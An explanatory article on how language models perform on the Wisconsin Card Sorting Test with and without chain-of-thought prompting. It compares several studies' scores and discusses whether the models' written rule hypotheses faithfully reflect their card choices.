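# Chain-of-thought prompting and a model's stated rules in a card-sorting task

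## The card-sorting task and the request to reason aloud

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player sorts cards by a rule that the examiner keeps secret. The examiner says only whether each card was placed correctly. Once the player has clearly found the rule, the examiner changes it without telling the player. Psychologists have used the test since the 1940s, mostly to see how readily people drop a habit that has stopped working.

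More recently, researchers have given the task to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text piece by piece as a continuation of the text they receive. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) tested three such models in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* and found that performance depended heavily on the prompt. Models that had to name a card at once nearly always failed. With the cards described in words, the same models sorted about as well as people when told to write out their reasoning first. That reasoning includes a hypothesis about the hidden rule, but a high score doesn't show whether the hypothesis describes how the model picks its cards.

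### Four key cards and a hidden rule

Four key cards stay in front of the player throughout. They usually show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and *The Influence of Second Language (L2) Proficiency on Cognitive Control* uses this set too. No two key cards share a colour, shape or number. The player matches each new card to one of the four. A card with one green cross, for example, belongs with the green stars if the hidden rule is colour, with the yellow crosses if it is shape, and with the red triangle if it is number. It doesn't match the blue circles in colour, shape or number.

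*The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009) describes the conventional form of the test. The player has 128 cards to sort, the rule changes after ten correct matches in a row, and the test ends after six completed rules or when the cards run out. Hao and colleagues used a 64-card version and kept the run of ten. Other researchers who test models have changed more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) changes the rule after five correct matches in a row. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes it after a fixed number of trials, so a change can come before the model has found a rule to give up.

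The table below shows six trials by an invented player. Right before these trials, the player sorted nine cards correctly by colour. After trial 1, the rule changes from colour to shape.

| Trial | New card | Colour, shape and number would send it to | Player's choice | Feedback | Rules still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | one green cross | green stars, yellow crosses, red triangle | green stars | right | colour |
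| 2 | three blue triangles | blue circles, red triangle, yellow crosses | blue circles | wrong | shape, number |
| 3 | two red stars | red triangle, green stars, green stars | green stars | right | shape, number |
| 4 | four green triangles | green stars, red triangle, blue circles | blue circles | wrong | shape |
| 5 | two yellow circles | yellow crosses, blue circles, green stars | blue circles | right | shape |
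| 6 | one blue star | blue circles, green stars, red triangle | green stars | right | shape |

After "wrong", the player can eliminate every rule that would have led to the chosen key card. After "right", the player can eliminate all the others. Both inferences assume that the rule hasn't changed. This makes trial 2 difficult, because a single "wrong" contradicts ten "rights" and the player has to conclude that the earlier evidence no longer applies.

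The card in trial 3 is ambiguous, meaning that it matches a key card on two or more features. Its two red stars match the two green stars in both shape and number, so the feedback "right" doesn't help the player choose between those rules. An onlooker also can't tell from this choice which of the two rules the player had in mind.

On trial 4 the player tries number and is wrong. Nyhus and Barceló call this an efficient error. After the old rule stops working, the player switches to one of the two remaining rules, happens to pick the wrong one, and then normally sorts correctly. Someone who reasons perfectly will make this error about half the time. If the player had instead gone back to colour on trial 4 and chosen the green stars, that would have been a perseverative error, which comes from continuing with a rule that used to be correct. The formula Hao and colleagues use also counts trial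 2 as perseverative, although no player could have predicted the change.

### Where the test comes from

Researchers used card sorting to study thought before the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test existed. *On the historical and conceptual background of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Eling, Derckx and Maes, 2008) traces the method from Narziss Ach's psychology of thinking, through Kurt Goldstein and Adhémar Gelb's work with brain-injured patients around 1920, to Harry Harlow, David Grant and their student Esther Berg. The test was the subject of Berg's master's thesis at the University of Wisconsin, *Objective technique for the measurement of flexibility in thinking*. Millisecond's *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (WCST)* dates the thesis to 1946. In 1948, Berg published an article on the test, and she and Grant published *A behavioral analysis of degree of reinforcement and ease of shifting*.

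The test became well known among clinicians because of Brenda Milner, who reported in 1963 that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobes, made more perseverative errors than patients with damage elsewhere. For decades clinicians treated a poor score as a sign of frontal damage. Nyhus and Barceló reviewed the later evidence and concluded that a poor score is not specific to frontal damage, because damage to the temporal lobes, the hippocampus and even the cerebellum can produce similar scores. Psychologists still use the test to measure cognitive flexibility, the ability to shift from one rule to another in response to feedback. But a score depends on several abilities, so the same low score can have quite different causes, in models as well as in people.

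### How a language model takes the test

A person remembers the last few cards, but a language model used in the ordinary way keeps nothing between requests. The program that runs the test therefore has to send the instructions, the earlier cards, the model's earlier choices, the feedback on each choice and the new card every time. The cards may be sent as pictures or as words; Li and colleagues write a card as "triangle green 4". The program picks the choice out of the model's text reply, adds the feedback to the transcript and sends the next request.

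Haznitrama and colleagues argue that having the transcript doesn't make the test too easy, because the transcript never contains the rule. The model still has to infer the rule from the pattern of verdicts, and infer it again after a change. They also tested eleven people, who averaged 0.782 from memory and 0.838 with the history in front of them, on a scale where 1 means no wasted guesses. This modest improvement fits the view that most of the difficulty lies in inferring the rule.

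The transcript can also include the model's own earlier reasoning, and the token counts that Hao and colleagues publish suggest that it did in their experiment. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted cards described in words, the last request of a session averaged about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) if the model only named its choices, and about 19,000 if it also wrote out its reasoning. A gap that large makes sense if the transcript still contained every earlier hypothesis.

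### Direct answering, chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

Under direct answering, which Hao and colleagues call "straight to answer", the model gives its choice without writing any reasoning first. Chain-of-thought prompting is an instruction to write out reasoning before answering. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published by Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022. Both conditions use the same trained network and differ only in the request. With chain-of-thought prompting, the choice comes after several sentences of the model's own text instead of straight after the card.

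This contrast is less clear in reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, whether or not anyone asks for it. Li and colleagues include OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 in this group. Asking such a model for only its choice restricts the final answer, but the model may well have reasoned at length already. That is probably why o1-preview averaged 66.57 across six cognitive tests, including card sorting, when it had to produce its choice directly, and a similar 64.94 when it could write freely. A clean comparison of writing with not writing therefore needs models that don't reason by default, such as the three that Hao and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024).

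In their chain-of-thought condition, Hao and colleagues told the models to put three things into words: their observations, their hypotheses about the current rule, and a justification for the sorting decision. Here is an invented reply of that kind, written for trial 4 in the table:

> *Observations:* The new card shows four green triangles. Sorting by colour stopped working two cards ago. My last match, two red stars with two green stars, was right.
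>
> *Hypothesis about the current rule:* The rule is now number.
>
> *Justification:* The new card has four figures, and the key card with four figures shows blue circles.
>
> *Choice:* Four blue circles.

The middle sentence gives the stated rule, which is the rule in force according to the written reasoning. The followed rule is the rule, or set of rules, that would have produced the model's actual choice. In this example, the stated rule and the followed rule are both number.

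### Three questions about a stated rule

The rule stated in the invented reply is incorrect, because the rule in force on trial 4 is shape. The examiner knows this, but the model has no way to determine it.

The rule stated in the reply fits the feedback so far. Since the rule change, the verdicts have ruled out only colour, so number is as good a guess as shape. The guess turns out to be wrong because of bad luck, not bad reasoning. It would be a mistake to write "number" again on trial 5, after the feedback has ruled it out.

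Number leads to the blue circles and the model chose the blue circles, so its stated rule and its choice agree, but that doesn't show that the rule produced the choice. Suppose that on trial 6 the model writes that the rule is shape and matches the blue star to the green stars. The statement is correct, fits all the feedback since the change, and agrees with the choice. But the transcript also includes trial 3, where a card with stars was matched to the green stars and the feedback was "right". A model that just repeated that pairing would make the same choice without using its sentence about shape, and its reply would read the same.

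Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the choice, and plausible if a reader finds it a convincing account of the choice. Plausibility depends only on the text and the reader, but faithfulness depends on what happened in the model, so reasoning can be one without the other. A model that has been told "wrong" twice in a row might write "colour has worked ten times, so I'll stay with colour". If it does sort by colour for that reason, its account is faithful even though the decision is poor. If a model repeats old pairings while writing tidy sentences about shape, its account is plausible but unfaithful. Reasoning can also be partly faithful, giving one real cause and leaving out another.

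Asking people to state a rule can also change the behaviour that the rule is supposed to describe. In a doctoral thesis that used classification tasks other than the Wisconsin test, Hislop (1970) found that having people put their rules into words before and after classifying changed which features they attended to and how far their stated hypotheses controlled their sorting. The difficulty of describing the items also affected whether people's stated rules covered all the features they were using. Card sorting has an advantage here because its items are easy to describe, as in "four green triangles".

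Having only three rules also helps the examiner. Hao and colleagues told their models that the rule would depend on number, colour or shape alone, never on a combination, so an examiner can usually tell which rule a model is stating without much interpretation. (Scores dropped when they left out the sentence about combinations.) On an unambiguous card, the three rules lead to three different key cards and the fourth key card fits none of them, so the choice is evidence of the rule behind it. The examiner also knows the true rule and can work out after every verdict which rules are still possible. Checking whether a stated rule is correct and whether it fits the feedback is then routine, and only the question of what produced the choice needs an experiment. Few tasks separate these questions so clearly. In a long essay or a legal argument, people can disagree about what the stated reason was.

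The small number of rules also has drawbacks. If a model wrote down one of the three rules at random, it would still match the rule the model followed on about a third of the unambiguous cards. A strong model might also keep track of three rules easily without writing anything, so its written hypotheses could be right on every trial and still play no part in its choices. This is less plausible for the models Hao and colleagues tested, which nearly always failed when they had to answer directly. Writing evidently helped those models, though it could have done so without the stated rule determining which card they picked.

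## What changed when models reasoned aloud while sorting cards

Hao and colleagues tested three models on cards described in words. When the models answered directly, they averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 runs of ten correct matches per session. With chain-of-thought prompting, they averaged between 4.6 and 5.0. People averaged 4.73. But other researchers have found models that sort badly even after very long reasoning, and one model that sorted well without reasoning first.

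### The experiment and its scores

Hao and colleagues tested each of the two prompts with cards shown as pictures and cards described in words. Each model completed each of the four combinations ten times, with a new arrangement of cards and a new order of rules each time. For comparison, 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 35 sorted pictures of the cards in a web browser by pressing buttons.

The main score is the number of categories completed, where a category is a run of ten correct matches. In practice the maximum is five. Each rule change normally causes at least one wrong match, so completing six categories would take at least 65 cards, and a session has 64. The table gives averages per session. Its last column can be calculated from the two error columns.

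| Player | Cards | Prompt | Categories completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors | Cards sorted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | words | direct | 0.3 | 11.6 | 28.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | words | chain of thought | 4.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | pictures | direct | 0.2 | 6.2 | 32.7 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | pictures | chain of thought | 2.5 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | words | direct | 0.4 | 10.1 | 29.9 | 38% |
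| Gemini 1.5 Pro | words | chain of thought | 4.8 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | pictures | direct | 0.1 | 1.7 | 40.0 | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | pictures | chain of thought | 2.9 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | words | direct | 0.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | words | chain of thought | 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | pictures | direct | 0.1 | 3.1 | 24.5 | 57% |
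| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | pictures | chain of thought | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 85% |
| People | pictures | direct | 4.73 | 6.87 | 2.80 | 85% |

Claude completed five categories, the maximum, in all ten sessions with text input and chain-of-thought prompting. Hao and colleagues call this better than human, but the result supports only "human level", because the test can't distinguish well between Claude and people when most people also reach the maximum. The average and spread of the human scores imply that 22 of the 30 people completed five categories and the other eight completed four.

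Counting categories also makes the effect of the prompt look larger than it does card by card, because one error resets the count toward a category to zero. When Claude answered directly from pictures, it placed 57% of the cards correctly but completed a category in only one session out of ten. With chain-of-thought prompting, it placed 85% correctly and completed nearly five categories. Both measures improved, but "from almost nothing to human level" describes the change in completed categories better than the change in card-by-card accuracy.

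Most of the perseverative errors in the chain-of-thought rows are the unavoidable first errors after a rule change, which is why the counts look high for players who are doing well. On unambiguous cards, a player who never wastes a guess would make about 8.5 errors in a session, with an average of one before finding the first rule and about one and a half after each of the five rule changes. People made 9.7 errors in total, and Claude made 8.3 when it reasoned about cards in words, so Claude had almost no room to improve.

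### Two ways of failing without writing

Hao and colleagues describe the directly answering models as close to random. Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the story.

With cards in words, GPT-4o completed an average of 0.30 categories over ten sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.48, which means that three sessions completed one category and seven completed none. The rule never changes in a session without a completed category, so such a session can't contain a perseverative error. All 116 of GPT-4o's perseverative errors must therefore come from the other three sessions, an average of about 39 per session.

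In the three sessions, GPT-4o completed its first category on card 12 on average, with 52 cards left. In a deck of all 64 combinations, two rules lead to the same key card a quarter of the time. A player who kept the old rule to the end would therefore get about 13 of the 52 cards right by chance and 39 wrong, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's record. It seems to have found the first rule quickly and then sorted by it for the rest of the session, despite being told "wrong" dozens of times. The same calculation gives about 32 perseverative errors per session for Claude, in the five sessions where it completed a category, and about 25 for Gemini, in its four. Both models also persisted with the old rule, but less completely than GPT-4o.

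In most sessions with direct answering, the model never kept to any rule for ten cards. In the rest, it found a rule but could not abandon it, the failure Milner described in her patients. Chain-of-thought prompting removed both problems when the cards were described in words.

Three explanations fit the improved scores. Writing down a hypothesis may have helped, because a model that has written "the rule is colour" and then receives the verdict "wrong" has an explicit claim to reject. The prompt also made the models write down observations, and these may have included the latest verdict, which a model answering directly could more easily overlook. Finally, any extra text gives a model more computation before it chooses a card.

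Long replies weren't necessary. By the last card of a session, the transcripts with reasoning were longer than those without it by about 200 tokens per card for GPT-4o and Claude, but by only about 50, or two or three short sentences, for Gemini. Gemini still completed slightly more categories than GPT-4o.

### Pictures, alien planets and combined rules

Reasoning helped less when the cards came as pictures, except for Claude. Hao and colleagues checked how accurately the models read the cards. Claude identified every colour, shape and number. The other two also got every colour and shape right, but Gemini misread the number on 2.2% of cards and GPT-4o on 3.4%. (GPT-4o also nearly always counted six cards in a picture of five.) Each picture shows five cards, so if GPT-4o's mistakes were spread evenly, it misread at least one number on about one trial in six. A single misreading can make the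 right rule look wrong and make the model start searching again. Hao and colleagues attribute the gap to these misreadings, which is consistent with Claude making none and losing almost nothing when the cards came as pictures.

The main benefit of reasoning aloud can't be that it turns pictures into words, which a model might find easier to compare. Models that answered directly failed almost as badly when the cards were given as words as when they were given as pictures.

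The models could also have learned a good strategy for the Wisconsin test from their training data, since psychologists have written about it for decades. Hao and colleagues therefore invented a version with the same logic about an alien civilisation, in which the models had to sort planetary systems by type of orbit, composition of the atmosphere or number of moons. All three models struggled again with direct answering, and with chain-of-thought prompting they did about as well as on the original. This makes it unlikely that they depended on remembered facts about red triangles and green stars. They could still have recognised the test, though, because it kept three features with four values each and a rule that changes after ten correct answers. Hao and colleagues take the result as evidence of genuine flexibility, but a change of vocabulary is not enough to support that claim.

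For the question of stated rules, the most interesting check by Hao and colleagues was removing the sentence in the instructions that excluded combinations of features. They kept everything else, including the request for reasoning, and the scores fell. The removed sentence was almost redundant, because the one before it already limited the rule to a single feature.

| Model | Categories with the sentence | Categories without it | Growth of the final transcript |
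| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 2.6 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 3.5 | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 4.7 | 8% |

Gemini's results also became more uneven, with the standard deviation rising from 0.42 to 2.01 categories. One likely explanation is that the models started to consider combined rules, such as "red triangles go together", and used up cards testing them. The model whose score fell most also had the largest increase in transcript length, which is consistent with it writing down more complicated hypotheses. If that is what happened, the models made worse choices because their hypotheses got worse.

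The evidence is indirect, however. Hao and colleagues do not report how many combined hypotheses the replies contain. The failures could also have made the transcripts longer, since a model that is told "wrong" more often has more to explain. And even if a model considers combined rules, what it writes about them may not affect its choice.

### What the choices can't settle

Hao and colleagues recorded every reply word for word, but their program needed only the chosen key card from each. All six of their performance scores depend on the sequence of choices and verdicts, and none compares the hypothesis in a reply with the choice that follows it. The study therefore does not report agreement, the share of trials on which the stated rule is among the rules that fit the choice.

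Claude's high scores don't show how often its stated rule matched the card it chose. Given how well it sorted, it may have stated the correct rule on nearly every card, and agreement would then be high as well, but nobody has reported this. A model could also write a vague or outdated hypothesis and still pick the right key card. The supplement includes only one example of a typical exchange, which isn't enough to establish a rate. Hao and colleagues have put their code and experimental data online, so someone could do the counting without running the models again.

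Hao and colleagues explain their main result by suggesting that reasoning prompts help models keep "more stable internal representations of task rules". This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't look inside the models, and couldn't have for closed commercial systems. Testing whether stating a hypothesis matters in particular would require at least one more prompt, which asks for the same amount of writing but no hypothesis. This study compared the full set of reasoning instructions only with no writing at all.

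### Models that failed with reasoning, and one that succeeded without

A year earlier, Kennedy and Nowak had tested four models on a shorter version of the task, with the cards described in words, in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models* (2024). They told the models to answer with only a card number. Each model played eight sessions of 25 trials. Every card was unambiguous, and the rule changed after six correct matches in a row. GPT-3.5 Turbo placed 25% of the cards correctly, the rate expected from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 28.5% and Llama 70B 32%.

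GPT-4 reached 82% without writing a hypothesis. Kennedy and Nowak calculate that a player that can switch rules should get at least 75% even with bad luck, because it needs at most two wrong guesses for every six correct matches. With average luck, a player that wastes no guesses would get roughly 80% in a session this short, so GPT-4 did about as well as a player can.

Kennedy and Nowak also gave the three weaker models a version in which the rule never changed. Llama scored between 91% and 100% with each of the three rules, while GPT-3.5 could sort by number, scoring 94%, but not by shape or colour. Gemini scored between 98% and 100% with each rule, so it could find a rule and apply it without reasoning aloud. It struggled when the rule changed, much as in the sessions of Hao and colleagues where a model kept using the first rule that worked.

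De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) report the worst results for models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, a follow-up to their 2025 preprint, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) on sessions of 102 unambiguous cards. The rule changed every 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had found it. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 77% for healthy adults in a 1997 study they cite.

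These models wrote almost nothing before choosing. One prompt, which included advice on strategy, asked for only the option number. The other two asked for the name of the sorting principle and then the number, as in "color – 1". With those two prompts, the models stated a rule without any reasoning, and doing so didn't consistently help. Two of the three prompts included strategy advice, and six of the eight models did worse with the one that also made them name the principle. Those two prompts also differed in layout, so naming the principle may not have caused the lower scores. Still, stating a rule before choosing doesn't seem to be enough to improve scores.

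A reply such as "color – 1" would also make it easy to measure how often the stated rule agrees with the choice. On an unambiguous card, a program could check whether option 1 matches by colour. De Langis and colleagues report how often the choices were correct, but not how often the stated rule fitted the chosen card.

De Langis and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 scored between 14% and 30%, no better than ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which scored between 28% and 33%. Qwen3-8B scored 47% and 53% with two of the prompts but only 22% with the third. The older Qwen2-7B scored between 30% and 39%, but the two Qwen models belong to different generations, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The models were often still reasoning when they reached the 30,000-token limit, and their reasoning included invented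 cards and irrelevant digressions. After a correct match, Qwen3-8B wrote "But maybe the rule changed?", despite the prompt's instruction to keep a rule that works.

The instructions may have caused part of the weakness. Several prompt templates in the paper's appendix include a worked example that is supposed to show sorting by number but matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is a match by shape. The main prompts with strategy advice don't contain this mistake, but scores with them are also low, so the faulty example can't explain all of the weakness.

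### Models that beat people

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reworded the task, changed the rule after eight correct matches in a row, and compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people did. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, did as well as people. Four of the five models came close to the strategy of keeping a rule after "correct" and switching after "incorrect".

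In each round, the prompt listed the model's previous choices and their outcomes and asked for a new choice. The main text doesn't specify whether the models could write out their reasoning first. This matters because the Claude version was the same one Hao and colleagues used, and in their tests it failed when it answered directly but excelled with chain-of-thought prompting. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, would have reasoned in any case. The other three models' high scores aren't evidence for or against the benefit of writing out reasoning.

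The "non-human" part of the title rests partly on the kinds of error. The paper's human participants made more non-perseverative errors than perseverative ones, while all the models except DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse. Even a perfect player makes more perseverative errors than other errors, so this pattern need not mean the models were stubborn. The people Hao and colleagues tested also made more perseverative errors (6.87) than other errors (2.80), so on this measure they resemble those models more than they resemble the paper's human participants.

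Li and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices in the decision-making study. It estimates how strongly a player reacts to "correct" and to "incorrect", and how consistently the player chooses the best-looking option. All three estimates were higher for the language models than for people, again except for DeepSeek-R1, which reacted more strongly than people only to "incorrect". The estimates are based only on choices and feedback, so two models with the same estimates could have written quite different reasons for their choices.

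### Why the results differ

| Study | Text before the choice | Cards per session | When the rule changed | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao and colleagues, cards in words | none | 64 | after 10 correct in a row | 37–39% |
| Hao and colleagues, cards in words | observations, hypothesis, justification | 64 | after 10 correct in a row | 84–87% |
| Kennedy and Nowak | none | 25 | after 6 correct in a row | GPT-4 82%, others 25–32% |
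| de Langis and colleagues, ordinary models | none, or the name of a rule | 102 | after 10–15 cards | 12–52% |
| de Langis and colleagues, reasoning models | long reasoning | 102 | after 10–15 cards | 14–53% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because, of the three studies in the table, only the one by Hao and colleagues used ambiguous cards, which a player can sort correctly with the wrong rule.

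Much of the conflict between the studies disappears when similar conditions are compared. In all three, most models that wrote nothing before answering, or only the name of a rule, did badly. The poor scores of the ordinary models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* should therefore be compared with Hao and colleagues' results for direct answering, and they don't contradict the success of chain-of-thought prompting.

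The small reasoning models are an exception, because they wrote far more than Claude or GPT-4o and still failed. Their size is probably the main reason. A model with 8 billion parameters that invents cards in its reasoning gains nothing from rereading it. The set-up was also harder, because the rule changed on a schedule and could change just as a slow player was about to find it. De Langis and colleagues found that accuracy fell over the session for all six text-only models. Writing a hypothesis seems to help only a model that can keep its written account consistent with the cards and the verdicts.

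GPT-4 is an exception in the other direction. Its sessions were short, and Kennedy and Nowak had told it to try a different rule after a wrong match and keep the rule after a correct one. Such advice can partly replace a written hypothesis. In de Langis and colleagues' tests, a prompt with similar advice raised Llama 3.1 70B from 31% to 50% and Qwen2-72B from 32% to 48%, though it did little or nothing for some smaller models. But Gemini 1.5 Pro failed at the task with the same instructions and equally short sessions, so something about GPT-4 itself must have mattered too.

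GPT-4's result is the awkward one for anyone who wants to infer a model's reasons from its text, because a model that doesn't need to write a hypothesis may not use the one it writes. Stronger models, including some that Haznitrama and colleagues tested in 2026, have since replaced all of the models in these studies, and they are more likely to be able to sort cards without reasoning aloud.

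## How a written hypothesis becomes part of the search

If a model writes "the rule is number" before choosing a card and the sentence stays in the transcript, the model reads it again with the next card, along with the verdict on its previous choice. The written hypothesis is then part of the evidence for later choices and can affect them too. This could explain much of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. It also means that the written hypotheses can't be used to describe how the same model sorts when it writes nothing.

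### From one card to the next

A language model produces each piece of text from all the text before it, so a written hypothesis can influence the choice at the end of the same reply. If the program sends the whole reply back with the next request, the hypothesis can influence every later reply too.

The table below shows the invented player from the first section just after the rule has changed from colour to shape. The player is now a model that writes a hypothesis before each choice.

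| Trial | Written hypothesis | Choice | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Colour has worked ten times, so the rule is colour. | three blue triangles with the blue circles | wrong |
| 3 | Colour failed, so it's shape or number. I'll try number. | two red stars with the green stars | right |
| 4 | Number worked, but shape would have led to the same card. I'll stay with number. | four green triangles with the blue circles | wrong |
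| 5 | Number failed, so only shape is left. | two yellow circles with the blue circles | right |

On the next card, the model can read "only shape is left" and the verdict "right", then look for the key card with the same shape. Without the written sentences, the raw record still contains all the information it needs, but on every card it has to compare the earlier cards with the key cards it chose, work out that the ten successes with colour came before the change, and exclude colour and number again. Under direct answering, it has to finish this work before it writes the first word of its reply.

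The text also records which rule the model was testing when its choice fits more than one. The card on trial 3 is ambiguous, so only the written hypothesis shows that the model was testing number.

Rereading can also do harm, because an overconfident sentence can distort how the model interprets later feedback for as long as it stays in the transcript. Suppose that on trial 4 the model had written "number worked, so the rule is number", without mentioning shape. After the next "wrong", it might have concluded that the rule had changed again and gone back to colour.

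The text could help or hurt in this way. High scores are consistent with this explanation, but only an experiment that edits the text can show whether a model uses its hypotheses this way.

### When the earlier reasoning disappears

Some systems delete a reasoning model's long reasoning after it answers and keep only the final reply. This varies between developers and between versions of the same model, so anyone comparing stated rules across trials needs to know whether the reasoning was kept.

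Without its earlier reasoning, the model can still work out the possible rules again from its past choices and the verdicts, but it can't look up which rule it was testing on an ambiguous card. A short final summary can prevent some of this loss. Haznitrama and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason before every choice and then write a very short summary. In one printed example, the model repeats in its summary that its first hypothesis was wrong and that it will now match by colour. A system that deleted the reasoning but kept this summary would still preserve the hypothesis for later turns.

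The setting also affects how to interpret a model that states the same rule five times in a row. If its earlier replies remain in the transcript, it may be copying its last hypothesis. If the transcript keeps only choices and verdicts, the model must have inferred the rule again each time, so the repetition is better evidence that it can extract the rule from the feedback.

### Finding a rule and then losing it

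Card sorting is one of the three neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted for language models in NeuroCognition. They tested ten reasoning models from 2025. The easy version of card sorting has the usual three rules, each used twice, and allows 64 choices. The hard version adds the card's background colour as a fourth rule, and the player has to complete eight rules within 96 choices. All ten models reasoned before choosing, so we can't tell from the results how much the writing contributed.

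For each completed rule, the score is five (the required run of correct matches) divided by the number of choices the model needed. Uncompleted rules count as zero, and the final score is the average. Since rule changes make some errors unavoidable, a player who never wastes a guess would average about 0.79 with three rules and no ambiguous cards. Lucky matches can raise the score above that.

The table shows scores on the easy version. Its last two columns give the share of wrong choices after a model had found a rule. Haznitrama and colleagues count a rule as found after three correct matches in a row.

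| Model | Score, words | Score, pictures | Wrong after finding the rule, words | Wrong after finding the rule, pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.804 | 0.861 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.764 | 0.800 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.841 | 0.107 | 0% | 34% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.836 | 0.336 | 0% | 43% |
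| o4-mini | 0.789 | 0.347 | 2% | 32% |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.773 | 0.108 | 0% | 40% |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.300 | 0.191 | 31% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.420 | 77% | 23% |

The eleven people in the human baseline averaged 0.815 with words and 0.786 with pictures when they sorted from memory. Eight models did about as well as the people did with words, but only four did with pictures. On the hard version with pictures, people averaged 0.737, and the same four models scored between 0.710 and 0.806. None of the other models scored above 0.28.

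Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that most errors by the weaker models on pictures came after the model had found the right rule. Their published rates don't quite establish this. A 43% error rate after finding a rule is high, but it doesn't show what share of all errors happened at that stage. Their other measure counts returns to a rule that the feedback has already excluded, which can also happen before a model finds the right rule. Grok 4.1 Fast needed about 38 choices on average to complete its first rule with easy pictures, so it could have made many errors before finding that rule.

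Losing a rule is still a serious problem for several models, even though a written rule should be easy to keep. Both Grok models and GLM 4.5V made no errors after finding a rule when the cards were presented in words, so they were able to keep one. With pictures, they may have misread the cards, as GPT-4o and Gemini did in Hao and colleagues' tests, and dropped a correct rule as a result. This doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-VL, which lost the rule more often with words than with pictures.

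### Notes written by the program

Haznitrama and colleagues also tested whether models sort better with automatic notes. Before each new choice, the program added a list of up to six recent choices, showing which features each had matched on and whether it was correct. A line might record a correct match by symbol colour.

The notes tended to help with pictures, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was .14 on the easy version and .052 on the hard version, just above the usual threshold of .05. If the notes made no difference, an effect at least as large as the one on the hard version would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. With at most ten models and three runs of each test per model, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, or shown an apparent one by chance.

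Haznitrama and colleagues explain the trend by arguing that the notes put the current rule guess into words, which the ordinary transcript doesn't do. They found no significant benefit from notes on a spatial memory test, where the notes repeated information already in the transcript. But in their printed card-sorting example, the notes record every feature on which the chosen card matched, and don't seem to record the model's own guess. One line lists both number and symbol colour, although the model may have intended only one of them. The notes are therefore closer to the followed rule than to the stated rule.

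Any benefit with pictures could also have a simpler explanation. The program has an exact record of what each card shows, so its notes give the model correct information about earlier cards it may have misread. This could improve scores even if restating a hypothesis had no value.

The same example shows that keeping notes does not always stop a model from repeating a mistake. After four correct matches by colour, the model matched on both number and colour and was wrong. It then matched on the same two features again and was wrong again, although its notes should already have listed the first failure. In its next reply, it briefly considered number, which the feedback had ruled out, before settling on background colour.

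The human players weren't allowed to take notes, so they couldn't write down their hypotheses, even when they could see the full history of choices and verdicts. Seeing the history helped them a little, but the experiment can't show how much a written hypothesis would have added.

### What the text can describe

Hao and colleagues' models sorted well when they wrote out their reasoning but nearly always failed when they answered directly, so the written reasoning can't describe how they sorted without it. For example, "Colour failed, so I'll try shape" describes a change of rule, but GPT-4o seems to have kept its first rule to the end in the sessions where it answered directly.

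The written reasoning may still be a good description of how the model sorts while writing. If the model rereads "colour failed" and switches rules because of it, the sentence accurately reports a cause of the switch, partly because writing it helped cause the switch. Someone's working on paper can likewise be an accurate record of how they did a sum, even if they would have done it quite differently in their head. The prompt's large effect therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is unfaithful, only that the model does the task differently when it writes.

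### People who explain their choices

Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask people to speak while solving a task. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reporting thoughts from explaining them. People who think aloud say what is already going through their minds, which should leave their thinking largely unchanged. Explaining their choices makes them look for reasons and connections they might otherwise have ignored, which can change what they do next. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while describing or explaining one's thoughts tended to improve it.

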